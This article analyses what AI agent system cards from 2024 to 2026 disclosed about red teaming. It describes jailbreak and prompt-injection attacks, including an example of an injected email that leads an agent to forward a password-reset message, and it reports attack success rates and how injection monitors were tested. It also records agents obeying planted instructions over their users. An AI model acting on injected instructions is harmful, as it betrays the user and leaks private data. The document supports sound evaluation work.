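# What AI agent launch documents disclosed about their red teaming, 2024 to 2026

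## What a system card is and what the scope of a red-teaming test consists of

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. A chatbot would answer a question about flights with text, while an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the form and pay. Companies that launch agents often also publish a system card, which describes the product's risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards in place. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, pausing the agent when a monitor finds something that looks wrong, requiring the user to confirm a purchase, and blocking certain websites. Much of the evidence on whether safeguards work comes from red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to try to make it fail.

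From October 2024 on, Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, released agents that could browse the web, do research or operate a computer. Anyone assessing how well the safeguards on these products held up has to start with the launch documents. How much a reader can conclude from such a document depends on what the testers tried, which version they tested and how long they spent testing it.

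Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four conditions instead of choosing one. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in its environment, and handle vague or new tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model writes text, the software around it turns the text into an action such as a click or a command, and the result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next step. That software, which also supplies instructions and memory, is called the harness.

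System cards vary in what they contain. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), for the first OpenAI agent to have its own card, has sections on training, risk identification, red teaming, dangerous capabilities, mitigations and limitations. A 2023 US executive order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outside testers: to discover new risks, to stress-test mitigations, to add expertise the company lacks, and to get an independent view. As an example of a discovery, it reports that testers found the GPT-4o voice model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Red teaming is good at such discoveries because one success proves that a weakness exists. A campaign that finds nothing proves much less,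 and how much less can partly be calculated.

### Attacks by the user and attacks by a third party

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as a request for malware framed as role-play. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might read an email containing instructions to forward the latest password-reset email to a stranger, and do so.

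NIST attributes prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls some of the data try to issue instructions. Prompt injection often harms the user, while a jailbreak usually harms someone outside the conversation.

Sources use these terms inconsistently. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for the third-party attack and "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, which overlap with jailbreaks. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. For agents, it is clearer to reserve "prompt injection" for third-party attacks, because the two kinds of attack need different defences. Refusal training may stop an agent from producing malware for a user, but an injected instruction may ask for an ordinary task,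 such as forwarding an email, that developers would not train an agent to refuse outright. A confirmation box can alert a user to an injected instruction, but it does not stop a malicious user, who will click yes. A good result against jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence of resistance to injections, and vice versa.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) also require that the method be automatic or trivial for a person to apply, and that it produce answers as good as those from unrestricted access. A jailbreak that takes a tester a day to get one harmful answer is much less useful to an attacker.

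### What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

Developers also run tests that involve no attack. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen. A safeguard test assumes the model has that ability and measures how hard it is to access. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the "pre-mitigation" system, trained to answer every request, from the "post-mitigation" system, which has its safeguards on. Capability tests should use the pre-mitigation version, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. For safeguard tests, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume.

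The two kinds of test support different arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an "inability" case (the system cannot cause the harm) from a "red teamed" case (the system could, but stress tests have shown how robust the mitigations are). A new jailbreak can suddenly invalidate the red-teamed case but not the inability case, because the system has no harmful capability to unlock. A better model or an extra tool can invalidate the inability case even if no one attacks the product. System cards tend to report both kinds of result, and a reader who confuses them may take a model's failure at a hard task as proof that its safeguards work.

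### The parts of scope

Several papers list what a test report should contain. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes questions about who the evaluators were, what time, computing power and access they had, and which risks the exercise may have missed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer template based on 25 earlier papers. Six items matter most for an agent launch. One of them uses the terms "surface" and "connector". A surface is a part of the product through which an attack can arrive, and a connector is a link that lets the agent read or act in another service, such as cloud storage.

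| Part of scope | What a full account gives | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and their expertise | Who attacked, from inside or outside the company, with what background | A biologist and a web-security specialist find different failures |
| Hours or attempts | Time per tester, or the number of tries | Ten failed tries support a far weaker claim than ten thousand |
| Access | Whether testers knew how the safeguards worked, and which of them were switched on | A defence is easier to beat for someone who knows its design |
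| Configuration | Model version, harness, tools, permissions, active safeguards | A result for one combination may not carry over to another |
| Attack goals | What counted as a success | Sending a harmless email and emptying a cloud drive are very different harms |
| Areas left out | Surfaces, connectors or harms that nobody tried | Readers may otherwise take silence for coverage |

A single figure for testing time can mislead. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting, for each tester, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards, which gives a curve where a card might otherwise report a pass or a fail. If the curve stays flat for thirty hours and then climbs steeply, a twenty-hour campaign would have reported a clean result. Greater access can partly make up for limited time. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than any red team, *An Approach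 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the mitigations or loosened thresholds. Forty hours with those advantages might well be a stiffer test than two hundred without them, so the number of hours means little without a description of the testers' access.

Access also raises a problem of timing. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access, from early model snapshots with no mitigations to the finished product in public use. They write that only the last fully represents the safety profile in production, and by then users already have the product. A card published on launch day will therefore normally rest on tests of a slightly different version from the one released. Clymer and colleagues address this by requiring the tested safeguards to be a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, meaning that the deployed safeguards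 should be at least as strong. Unless the card identifies the version tested, readers can't check a developer's argument that it meets this requirement.

Evaluation reports have given little detail on these points. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 specified the testers' access and resources, and that none stated what changes would make its results obsolete. Two months before the Operator card, Ahmad and colleagues listed things a developer might disclose: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples. Their list did not include the hours spent testing or the number of attempts.

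A gap in a report is not evidence that the work wasn't done. The *Audit Cards* scores measure only how thoroughly the reports described the tests. The agent index uses "None found" where Staufer and colleagues could find no public information, and "None" where they had confirmed an absence. Developers can also have reasonable grounds for withholding details. A published jailbreak can help the next attacker, and UK AISI accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive. Neither reason seems to apply strongly to the number of testers, the hours they spent or the name of the version they tested.

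### Why an agent has so many configurations

A configuration is the exact combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions and active safeguards that the testers examined. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a browser, a terminal, an email connector and a cloud-storage connector, and the user can switch each on or off. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of tools. If the agent can also be set to ask before every action, ask only before risky ones, or never ask, there are 48 configurations. With two model versions and an optional monitor, there are 192, compared with two for a plain chatbot running on the same two models.

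No red team would test all of these combinations, and it doesn't need to. Testers can pick the ones that look most dangerous, such as every tool switched on and no confirmations required, and argue that the rest are safer. But some risks can arise only when tools are combined. An agent with only a browser may read a malicious page but has few private files to leak. An agent with only cloud storage has private files but may never read text from strangers. If an agent has both, an attacker could use a malicious page to make it leak the files, and testing each tool separately would miss this risk.

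Agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Refusal scores from chat are therefore a doubtful guide to an agent built on the same model. They may still be all that a reader gets, since at the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and unstandardised, and that some faults may show up only in real use.

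### Scoped conclusions

A scoped conclusion about safeguards covers only the configurations, attacks and testers that produced the evidence. An invented example of a conclusion without scope is "Our agent is protected against prompt injection." A scoped version would be "Six outside web-security specialists made 300 attempts over 40 hours to get version 2 of our agent to forward a private email. Browser and email were on, and confirmations were active. None of the attempts succeeded. Nobody tested the terminal."

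A sentence that covers only what was tested is of little use to the people deciding on a launch. The company is going to release the whole product, users will switch on the terminal, and somebody has to judge whether that is acceptable. This is a reason to state openly how the test results are extrapolated to the product. Clymer and colleagues do so by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones that a critic can attack separately. These include the claims that the test requests represent what real users would ask for, that the red teamers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment. A developer who writes these down can defend a conclusion wider than the raw results.

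### What a number of attempts can support

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. It means little without the set of attacks and the number of tries allowed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With p at 1%, ten tries succeed about 10% of the time and a hundred tries 63% of the time. A 1% rate sounds reassuring until one considers how cheaply an attacker can put the same hidden text on a hundred web pages.

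*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five injection tasks tried on an agent running a 2024 Claude model. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% over 25 tries. With a p of 57%, the formula gives almost 100% for 25 tries. The measured rate is lower because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, and an attack that almost never works on one task will keep failing there however often it works on others. The formula requires a single p that applies to every attempt, and a headline average seldom meets that condition.

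The second calculation applies to tests in which every attack fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This bound is the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with n straight failures. For the 300 failed attempts in the invented sentence, it is 1%, and at that rate, as above, an attacker with a hundred tries gets through more often than not. If the testers had spread their 300 attempts evenly over 48 configurations, each would have received about six. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few attempts, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 39% for any one configuration taken alone.

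Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but red teamers reuse ideas, so three hundred rewordings of one trick may amount to little more than one attempt. More seriously, both formulas hold only for attacks like those tested. When CAISI and the UK institute developed new attacks specifically for the Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one, an increase that no calculation on the old attacks would have predicted. In a later public contest, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* records at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models in the contest, though attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

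## October 2024: Claude's computer use and the first government tests

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. The launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), offered the feature to developers as a public beta and warned that it was experimental and error-prone. The feature ran on an upgraded version of the June 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic kept the same name for the upgrade, so only the date in the full label, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, differs.

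Developers supplied the computer that Claude operated. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explained on launch day that developers send the model screenshots, the model sends back commands, and the developers' own software carries them out. Anthropic published a demonstration harness with a Linux desktop, but developers could write their own and decide what else the agent could reach. Because many configurations were possible, it matters which ones Anthropic's testers chose.

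### What the launch documents contain

Three other sources accompanied the announcement. Anthropic's post *Developing a computer use model* covers the research and the case for release. The developer documentation included warnings. Anthropic's 14-page *Model Card Addendum* covers the two new Claude models and is the closest thing the launch had to a system card.

| Document | Testers | Hours or attempts | Configuration tested | Prompt injection |
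|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | US and UK AI Safety Institutes, for the model | No figure | No details | No mention |
| Development post | Anthropic's Trust & Safety teams | No figure ("extensive analysis") | No details | Named as a concern, without a success rate |
| Developer warnings | No mention | No figure | No details | Claude may obey text on web pages or in images; no success rate |
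| Model card addendum | Anthropic's teams and unnamed outsiders for computer use; the two institutes and METR for the model | No figure | Model named, but no harness or tools | Training and internal test sets, without a success rate |

The addendum has the most on red teaming, though little of it concerns the agent. In general tests of the two models, Anthropic's staff covered 14 policy areas in six languages and found the new Sonnet's overall harm rates similar to the June model's, or slightly better. For computer use, Anthropic reports "rigorous" red teaming by its own staff and by independent third parties. The findings are a short list of ways a user might abuse the feature: creating accounts or distributing content in bulk, getting round age checks, and filling in forms abusively. Anthropic judged none of these risks imminent. The addendum doesn't give the number of testers, their hours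 or the tasks they tried, so a reader can't tell how much testing supports that judgement.

Anthropic was much more exact about how well Claude could use a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 18.5%) using only screenshots and at most 15 steps. A better prompt and a limit of 50 steps raised the score to 22%. People score about 72%. The red-teaming paragraphs include no comparable details, even though the rise from 14.9% to 22% shows how much a result can depend on the configuration.

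The documents describe prompt injection differently. The addendum defines it as something "a malicious user" does, and reports that both models had become better at recognising adversarial prompts from a user. That attack is closer to a jailbreak than to an instruction planted in a web page, the more obvious danger for an agent that browses. The development post does describe attacks by third parties, noting that Claude might see malicious instructions in screenshots of an internet-connected computer.

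Anthropic's plainest statement about prompt injection was in its developer warnings. Willison quoted a caution box, present on launch day, which said that in some circumstances Claude "will follow commands found in content", even against the user's instructions. Anthropic thus admitted that its training against injection sometimes fails, but did not say how often. The addendum recommends that developers run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and to the internet, and have a person check sensitive tasks. Outside researchers, including Martin (2024) in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, demonstrated prompt injections against the beta within days of the launch.

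By early 2025, Anthropic's documentation also described classifiers that scanned screenshots for likely prompt injections. When they flagged one, Claude had to ask the user before its next action. Developers whose products had no human in the loop could ask Anthropic to turn this off, so the active safeguards could differ between customers. The documentation gives no detection rate for the classifiers. Anthropic later published attack success rates for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome.

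### The argument for an early release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels according to the catastrophic risks they pose, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. The upgraded Sonnet stayed at level 2, so it needed no stronger safeguards than those Anthropic already had in place.

In the development post, Anthropic used that finding to argue for releasing computer use. It said the feature mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the main concerns are present-day harms. Future models may need level 3 or 4 safeguards because they pose catastrophic risks, which computer use could make worse. Anthropic therefore considered it better to introduce the feature while models are at level 2 and learn from the problems before the stakes are high.

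The level 2 finding is a judgement about capability. Before release Anthropic tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its hacking skills and its software engineering, and concluded that it did not need level 3 safeguards. Anthropic then considered whether computer use changed the picture, and set out what it called preliminary reasoning:

- On weapons, the ability to use a computer adds little extreme risk unless the model also has the relevant knowledge and skills.
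- On hacking, a novice might use the feature to run attack scripts, but someone who needs that much help probably lacks the knowledge to be an extreme threat.
- On autonomy, clicking around a screen does not seem to be a necessary step towards the kind of software engineering that Anthropic tests for, so the existing tests still suffice.

None of these points depends on Claude's safeguards holding up under attack, so together they make what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability case. But that case covers only catastrophic harms. A model could, for example, send a stranger the user's saved password without any level 3 capability. For harms of that size, Anthropic's argument rests on the brief red-teaming findings, the precautions it asked developers to take, and Claude's unreliability. That unreliability is only partly reassuring, since an agent that completes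 under 8% of OSWorld's office tasks may still be able to click on a download link.

Anthropic's argument for releasing early could hold even if red teamers had found many weaknesses, because an early release is meant to expose weaknesses while they can do less harm. But Anthropic compares releasing now with first adding the feature to a more dangerous model. It does not discuss spending another month or two on injection tests with the same level 2 model, which would have kept the stakes just as low. The best defense of not waiting is probably that developers would find problems no test team would think of, and Anthropic did say it was releasing early to get their feedback. That supports some kind of early access, but it doesn't explain why the beta had to be open to every developer.

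### The joint evaluation by the two institutes

The launch-day addendum named three outside evaluators of the model but included none of their findings. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, since renamed CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, also since renamed) published theirs on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the launch. This was the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). METR, a research group that measures how well AI models work autonomously, published last, on 31 January 2025, according to the list in its *Evaluation reports*.

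Staff at each institute ran their own tests during a limited period of access and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results in four domains. The figures in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, sometimes above them with software tools | Findings unpublished |
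| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Scored 57% at improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result (48%) | Completed 66% of software engineering tasks (64%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards |

According to the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, UK AISI tested the safeguards with harmful requests from three collections: HarmBench, a public set of questions; a private set of questions about criminal activity; and AgentHarm, whose tasks require a model to do something harmful over several steps with simulated tools. For the two question sets, it used a jailbreak it had written for the June model, without adapting it to the new one. The new model complied with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests on a single try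 and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. For the criminal requests, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%.

On AgentHarm, a simple template raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI also checked whether its question jailbreak made the model less competent, which would have made the jailbreak less useful to an attacker. Accuracy on a set of hard but harmless science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. The upgrade's effect on the model's resistance varied by attack. One public attack worked on 19% of requests within 20 tries, down from 53% for the June model, while another worked better on the new model than on the old one.

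US AISI tried four jailbreaks on HarmBench requests and had a language model grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, while at least half scored 4 or 5 with any of the four jailbreaks. In a check on 50 examples, the grader gave the same score as US AISI's staff 32 times and came within one point 47 times. Errors of that size could change the exact percentages but could not produce a gap this wide.

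Like Anthropic, the institutes don't disclose how many people did the testing or for how many hours. This matters less here because they reported attacks that worked. The attacks were also mostly old ones, used with little or no modification, so a determined attacker could expect to do at least as well. Both institutes say the results match earlier research on other companies' models.

### Whether the institutes tested computer use

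The institutes tested the model in text-based agents they had built themselves, which ran commands in a Linux container. The agents had a command line, a Python interpreter, file editing tools, a program for analysing compiled code, and a way to submit an answer, but they could not view a screen or move a mouse. The evaluation therefore covered the model behind computer use but not the product Anthropic launched. The safeguard tests used jailbreaks and did not cover prompt injection.

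US AISI and UK AISI described their findings as preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a verdict on whether the system was safe or fit for release. They tested a pre-deployment version and noted that an updated one might give different results. They did not assess protections outside the model, which would include the monitoring Anthropic said it was setting up. They also expected real users, with more time, to find better ways around the safeguards. These limited conclusions are more specific than anything Anthropic published about its own red teaming of computer use.

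Anthropic's announcement accurately described the institutes' work as testing of the new Sonnet model, not of computer use. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* describes an agent that uses a computer "just from screenshots" and lists the joint evaluation as its external red teaming, but does not note that the institutes had used different tools. Someone reading only that entry might think the institutes had tested the agent, when they had tested only its model.

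CAISI filled part of the gap in January 2025 with its hijacking tests of the same model. They used simulated office, travel, Slack and banking tools, so they did not cover the screenshot interface either. But the new attacks, which the testers developed only in the office setting, also worked in the other three. That makes it more likely that similar attacks would have worked through the screenshot interface, although CAISI did not test this.

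### The Center for AI Policy's reading

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, drew a much stronger conclusion from the joint evaluation than the institutes did. It considered the safeguard and biology results together and called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It argued that a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall in any other industry.

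The group was right about the safeguards, since publicly available jailbreaks defeated them in most cases. Its claim about dangerous capabilities is weaker. The model outperformed experts on only one category of multiple-choice questions, about DNA and protein sequences, and only when it had software tools. The published tests did not measure whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and the institutes had not set a pass mark. The group's underlying disagreement with Anthropic is about capability. Anthropic's level 2 judgement implies that the model adds little to what a would-be attacker can already do, in which case weak safeguards matter little for catastrophic risk. If the model does add a lot, that judgement is wrong and the jailbreak results are alarming.

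The group also wanted Congress to authorise US AISI formally so it could continue this work. The institutes could test the model before launch only because Anthropic gave them access, and a developer can decline to do so, so the proposal doesn't depend on the biology results. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had refused UK AISI early access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

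## January to May 2025: Operator and deep research

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that does errands in a web browser, such as booking a table or ordering groceries. The first users were US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. OpenAI hosted Operator's browser itself, whereas developers using Claude's computer use had to supply the machine it ran on. Hosting the browser let OpenAI block certain sites and decide when the agent had to stop and ask the user, and it left far fewer configurations to test.

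OpenAI published the *Operator System Card* on the same day. It covers red teaming in more detail than anything Anthropic had published about computer use, and OpenAI extended it as the product changed.

### Who tested Operator, and which version

OpenAI recruited outside testers in twenty countries who were fluent in two dozen languages. The card names 48 people and two firms, Scale AI and Lysios. It doesn't describe their backgrounds, although readers can look some of them up by name. It also doesn't say how many testers worked on prompt injections and how many on jailbreaks, how many attempts they made, or how many hours they worked, so readers can't tell whether each person spent an afternoon or a month on testing.

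The testing had two stages. First, staff from OpenAI's safety, security and product teams tried a model with no safeguards, with instructions to step in before it did real harm. OpenAI used their findings to add initial safeguards. It then gave the outside testers access to Operator and asked them to get around those safeguards, including with prompt injections and jailbreaks. This order lets staff see what can go wrong without safeguards before outsiders concentrate on what the safeguards miss.

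OpenAI then added more safeguards in response to the external testers' findings, so the testers had attacked an earlier configuration than the one it launched. If OpenAI only added protections, the results would, if anything, overstate the launched version's vulnerability. The card doesn't state which version the testers had or whether they repeated their attacks after the fixes.

Operator acts on the live internet, which limited what testers could do. A tester has to let the agent act to find out whether a planted instruction can make it send private files to a stranger, and on a real website that could harm real people. OpenAI advised testers to avoid tasks that could cause such harm, and in certain cases testers built mock websites, databases or emails to demonstrate an attack safely. A tester can let an attack run to the end on a mock site, but has to guess what real sites and accounts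 would contain, and may leave out details that would have made the attack worse.

OpenAI acknowledged that because of this constraint the findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks", and gave that as a reason to start with a limited group of users. That decision fits the evidence well, but it protects less against prompt injection than against misuse. Having fewer users reduces the number of possible victims, but an attacker doesn't need a Pro subscription to plant instructions on a web page.

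### What the injection figures measure

To measure resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI built 31 scenarios that a program could check. A model with no mitigations followed the injected instructions 62% of the time. Adding warnings to its prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model followed them 23% of the time, or in about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one "truly concerning". The card doesn't describe the others, so readers can't check that judgement.

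OpenAI also built a monitor, a separate model that watches the screen and pauses Operator if it detects a possible injection. The monitor caught the one concerning case. It also caught all but one of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, a recall of 99%. OpenAI called the missed attack borderline and noted that it had not worked on Operator. Precision was 90%, so about one alarm in ten was false. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, or about one for every 300 screens.

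Precision would be much lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users may learn to dismiss its alarms. Willison (2025) reproduced an early false alarm, in which a user was making a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request" and Operator paused to ask whether it should follow that instruction.

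As a further protection, Operator asks the user to confirm important actions. OpenAI gave the unprotected model 100 typical tasks with no attacker involved. It made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%. On 607 tasks that called for a confirmation, the final model asked 92% of the time. Confirmations can also stop an injection, but the card doesn't report how often Operator asks for one when an attacker words the instructions to avoid it.

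### Test sets built from known attacks

Both injection sets consist of attacks OpenAI already knew about. The 31 scenarios are ones in which older versions of the model had failed, and the 77 attempts came from red teamers. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it kept any of these attacks aside while improving the model and the monitor. If it didn't, a good score mainly shows that OpenAI fixed the problems it had found.

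According to the card, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a single day after new discoveries in a red-teaming session. If both figures refer to the same 77 attempts, the monitor missed 16 of them before the update and one afterwards. The 79% is probably the better estimate of recall on unfamiliar attacks, though even that may be too high, since it presumably averages the new attacks with older ones the monitor already caught. The 99% is evidence that OpenAI can repair the monitor quickly, which is valuable, but OpenAI can only start once somebody has found the attack and OpenAI has heard about it.

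To measure resistance to new attacks, testers have to write new attacks against the finished system. CAISI did this with Claude in the hijacking tests it published six days before Operator's launch, and the new attacks worked far more often than the old ones. Two papers from May 2025 support the same conclusion. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), an academic benchmark, reports that some attacks succeeded against Operator in new injection scenarios that combined web pages with a desktop computer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a model trained on attacks that beat its predecessors may not resist unseen ones, even in the same scenario.

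*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which an attacking program revises after seeing how the defended system responds. Averaged over several defences on one small model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 points. These are research defences on models far smaller than Operator's, so the numbers don't apply to Operator, but adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often than fixed ones there too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) states that a defence's success on a fixed test set gives "a false sense of security".

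Sets of known attacks are still useful. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning red teamers' findings into automated tests so that a developer can check whether a behaviour persists as the model changes. Software companies similarly rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed. A bad score on known attacks is also informative, because an attacker could reuse them.

OpenAI's conclusions in the card mostly stay within these limits. It wrote that it had mitigated all known cases, that prompt injection remained a concern, and that it expected adversaries to craft new attacks. OpenAI was less careful in the launch post, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The post reports that the model recognised "all but one case" from an early internal red-teaming session but omits the 23%, so someone who read only the post would think the model much harder to fool. Willison quoted that claim on launch day and predicted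 that outsiders would find all kinds of new injections that worked. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an injection that made Operator leak a user's private data.

### Deep research and its delayed card

OpenAI released its next agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025, again to Pro subscribers. It searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published no system card with the launch, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that it did not discuss red teaming either. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who asked whether OpenAI had run automated tests but not yet done any red teaming.

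A day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025). In the note, OpenAI mentioned "rigorous safety testing" and a rating of Medium risk, and promised a system card when access widened to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card on 25 February, the day Plus users got access, according to Willison's post *Deep research System Card* (2025). As Mowshowitz reported it, OpenAI's position was that it tests a model before even a limited release, but has to publish the results only when Plus, free or API users get access.

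Mowshowitz had some sympathy with the idea that a slow, rationed tool was mostly harmless, but he pointed out that anyone could pay the $200. OpenAI's practice also counts against treating a Pro-only release differently, because it published Operator's card on the first day, when only Pro subscribers had access.

The delay makes the card harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers testing from before the Pro launch and from the three weeks before the wider release, when OpenAI did "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", but it doesn't date the individual exercises. OpenAI's web page introducing the card describes external red teaming "prior to releasing deep research", which could refer to either release. The published documents therefore don't clearly answer Brundage's question.

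According to the card, outside testers covered personal information, disallowed content, and regulated, dangerous or risky advice, as well as jailbreaks and prompt injections in general. The card doesn't say how many hours they spent, and its description of the method doesn't say how many testers there were. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's web version list 33 people and one firm, and 19 of those people also appear on the Operator list. Returning testers know the safeguards better but may bring fewer new ideas. Some testers got past refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings, but the card doesn't say how often this worked.

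### What the deep research tests support

The most detailed exercise concerned risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. OpenAI asked red teamers to create conversations that brought out unsafe behaviour and then rank the answers of several models, all with web browsing, by safety. The red teamers judged deep research safer than GPT-4o 59.2% of the time (±3.9 points), and safer than o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, 45.4% of the time. The card doesn't give the number of comparisons, but if ±3.9 is a 95% margin of error, there were roughly 600 with GPT-4o.

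The evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that red teamers ranked deep research safer than GPT-4o and slightly less safe than o3-mini. But a ranking shows only which of two answers is safer, and both may be dangerous. OpenAI also turned the red teamers' conversations into an automated test, in which 67% of deep research's answers were safe, compared with 40% of GPT-4o's. The red teamers had written the conversations to elicit unsafe answers, so deep research's rate of unsafe answers, about a third in this test, would be much lower in ordinary use.

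Another test reused the hardest examples from the red teaming of o3-mini. Deep research gave safe answers to 50% of them and o3-mini to 24%. OpenAI said o3-mini's low score was expected because testers had selected conversations in which that model had failed. Any set of known attacks can similarly make the model they came from look worse than it is, and make a different model look better.

For prompt injection, OpenAI wrote a new evaluation with five attacks, each in a text version and a multimodal one:

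| What the attack tried to make the agent do | Text: success before and after safety training | Multimodal: success before and after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.04%, 0% | 9.38%, 0% |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13%, 0% | 10.71%, 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50%, 0.51% | 18.52%, 2.63% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05%, 0% | 5.41%, 0% |
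| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51%, 0% | 13.51%, 0% |

OpenAI ran about 200 samples of each text attack and between 27 and 39 of each multimodal attack. After training, 1 of 985 text attempts and 1 of 181 multimodal attempts succeeded. These counts make the figures easier to assess than Operator's. A text attack that failed all 197 times could still have a true success rate as high as 1.5%. For a multimodal attack that failed all 32 times, the limit is about 9%.

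The attacks were weak even before the safety training, when at least 95% of the text attempts failed, so the later zeros don't show how the model would handle an attack that usually works. Nor does the gap between deep research's 4% and Operator's 62% show that deep research was more robust, because OpenAI built Operator's set from attacks that had succeeded before and doesn't say how it chose the ones for deep research.

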